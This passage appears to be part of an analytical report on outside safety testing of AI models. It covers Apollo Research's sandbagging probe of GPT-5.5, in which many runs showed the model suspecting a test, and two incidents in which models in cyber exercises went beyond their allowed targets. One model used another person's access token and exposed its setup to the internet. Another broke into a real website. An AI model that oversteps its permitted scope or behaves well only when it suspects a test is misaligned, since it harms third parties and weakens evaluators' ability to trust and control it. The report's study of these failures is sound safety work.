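Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows that an outsider's result may also need a caveat. Apollo told the model that a high score might lead to restrictions on its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

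OpenAI now gives evaluators a playbook on bringing out its models' full ability, and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible because ordinary users will have Codex too. The advice also doesn't obviously serve OpenAI's interests, since stronger setups tend to make a model look more dangerous. But if every evaluator starts from the same software, a fault in it could affect all their results. The playbook offers no before-and-after evidence that reports have improved. Its checklist would be a good standard for OpenAI's own system cards.

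The playbook does not cover keeping a model inside the test, which is what failed two months later. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in August. Its post is also this report's source for what the two outside testers told the company.

The first happened at the UK institute. Its researchers had given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. The researchers told the models which simulated networks they could attack. Between 25 and 28 July, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond those limits in 19 cases, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, it used someone else's access token and signed up for real online services. In the other, it briefly made part of its test setup reachable from the public internet. There is no evidence that this affected anyone.

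The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. According to OpenAI, the institute said one possible cause was that it had not explicitly told the models in its instructions how they could and couldn't use the open internet. The institute informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days after finding the problem.

The second incident resulted from a misconfiguration. The security firm Irregular was running hacking puzzles that should have been cut off from the internet, and it told the models that they were, but the connection was open. The made-up target in one puzzle happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular attributed the access to its own environment, paused the tests, and notified the people affected. It reported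 no damage beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

OpenAI attributed both incidents to a combination of the test configurations and increasingly capable models, and it promised to review its own part in outside testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, as well as when a test must stop and who must be told. A developer could reasonably settle all of these before handing over a model with its filters off. Irregular began writing a guide to running such tests securely.

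These failures also affect the results. If a model attacks the wrong website, the test doesn't show whether it can solve the puzzle, and a model with an unnoticed internet connection may have looked up the answer. Irregular's environment had produced related incidents with other companies' models, so one supplier's mistake could have distorted several developers' evidence. Bringing the work back in-house wouldn't obviously help, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, in the incident METR later investigated.

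Stricter isolation would prevent some accidents, but it may also make an outside evaluator's scores too low. The UK institute allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that can't download a tool may fail at something it could otherwise do.
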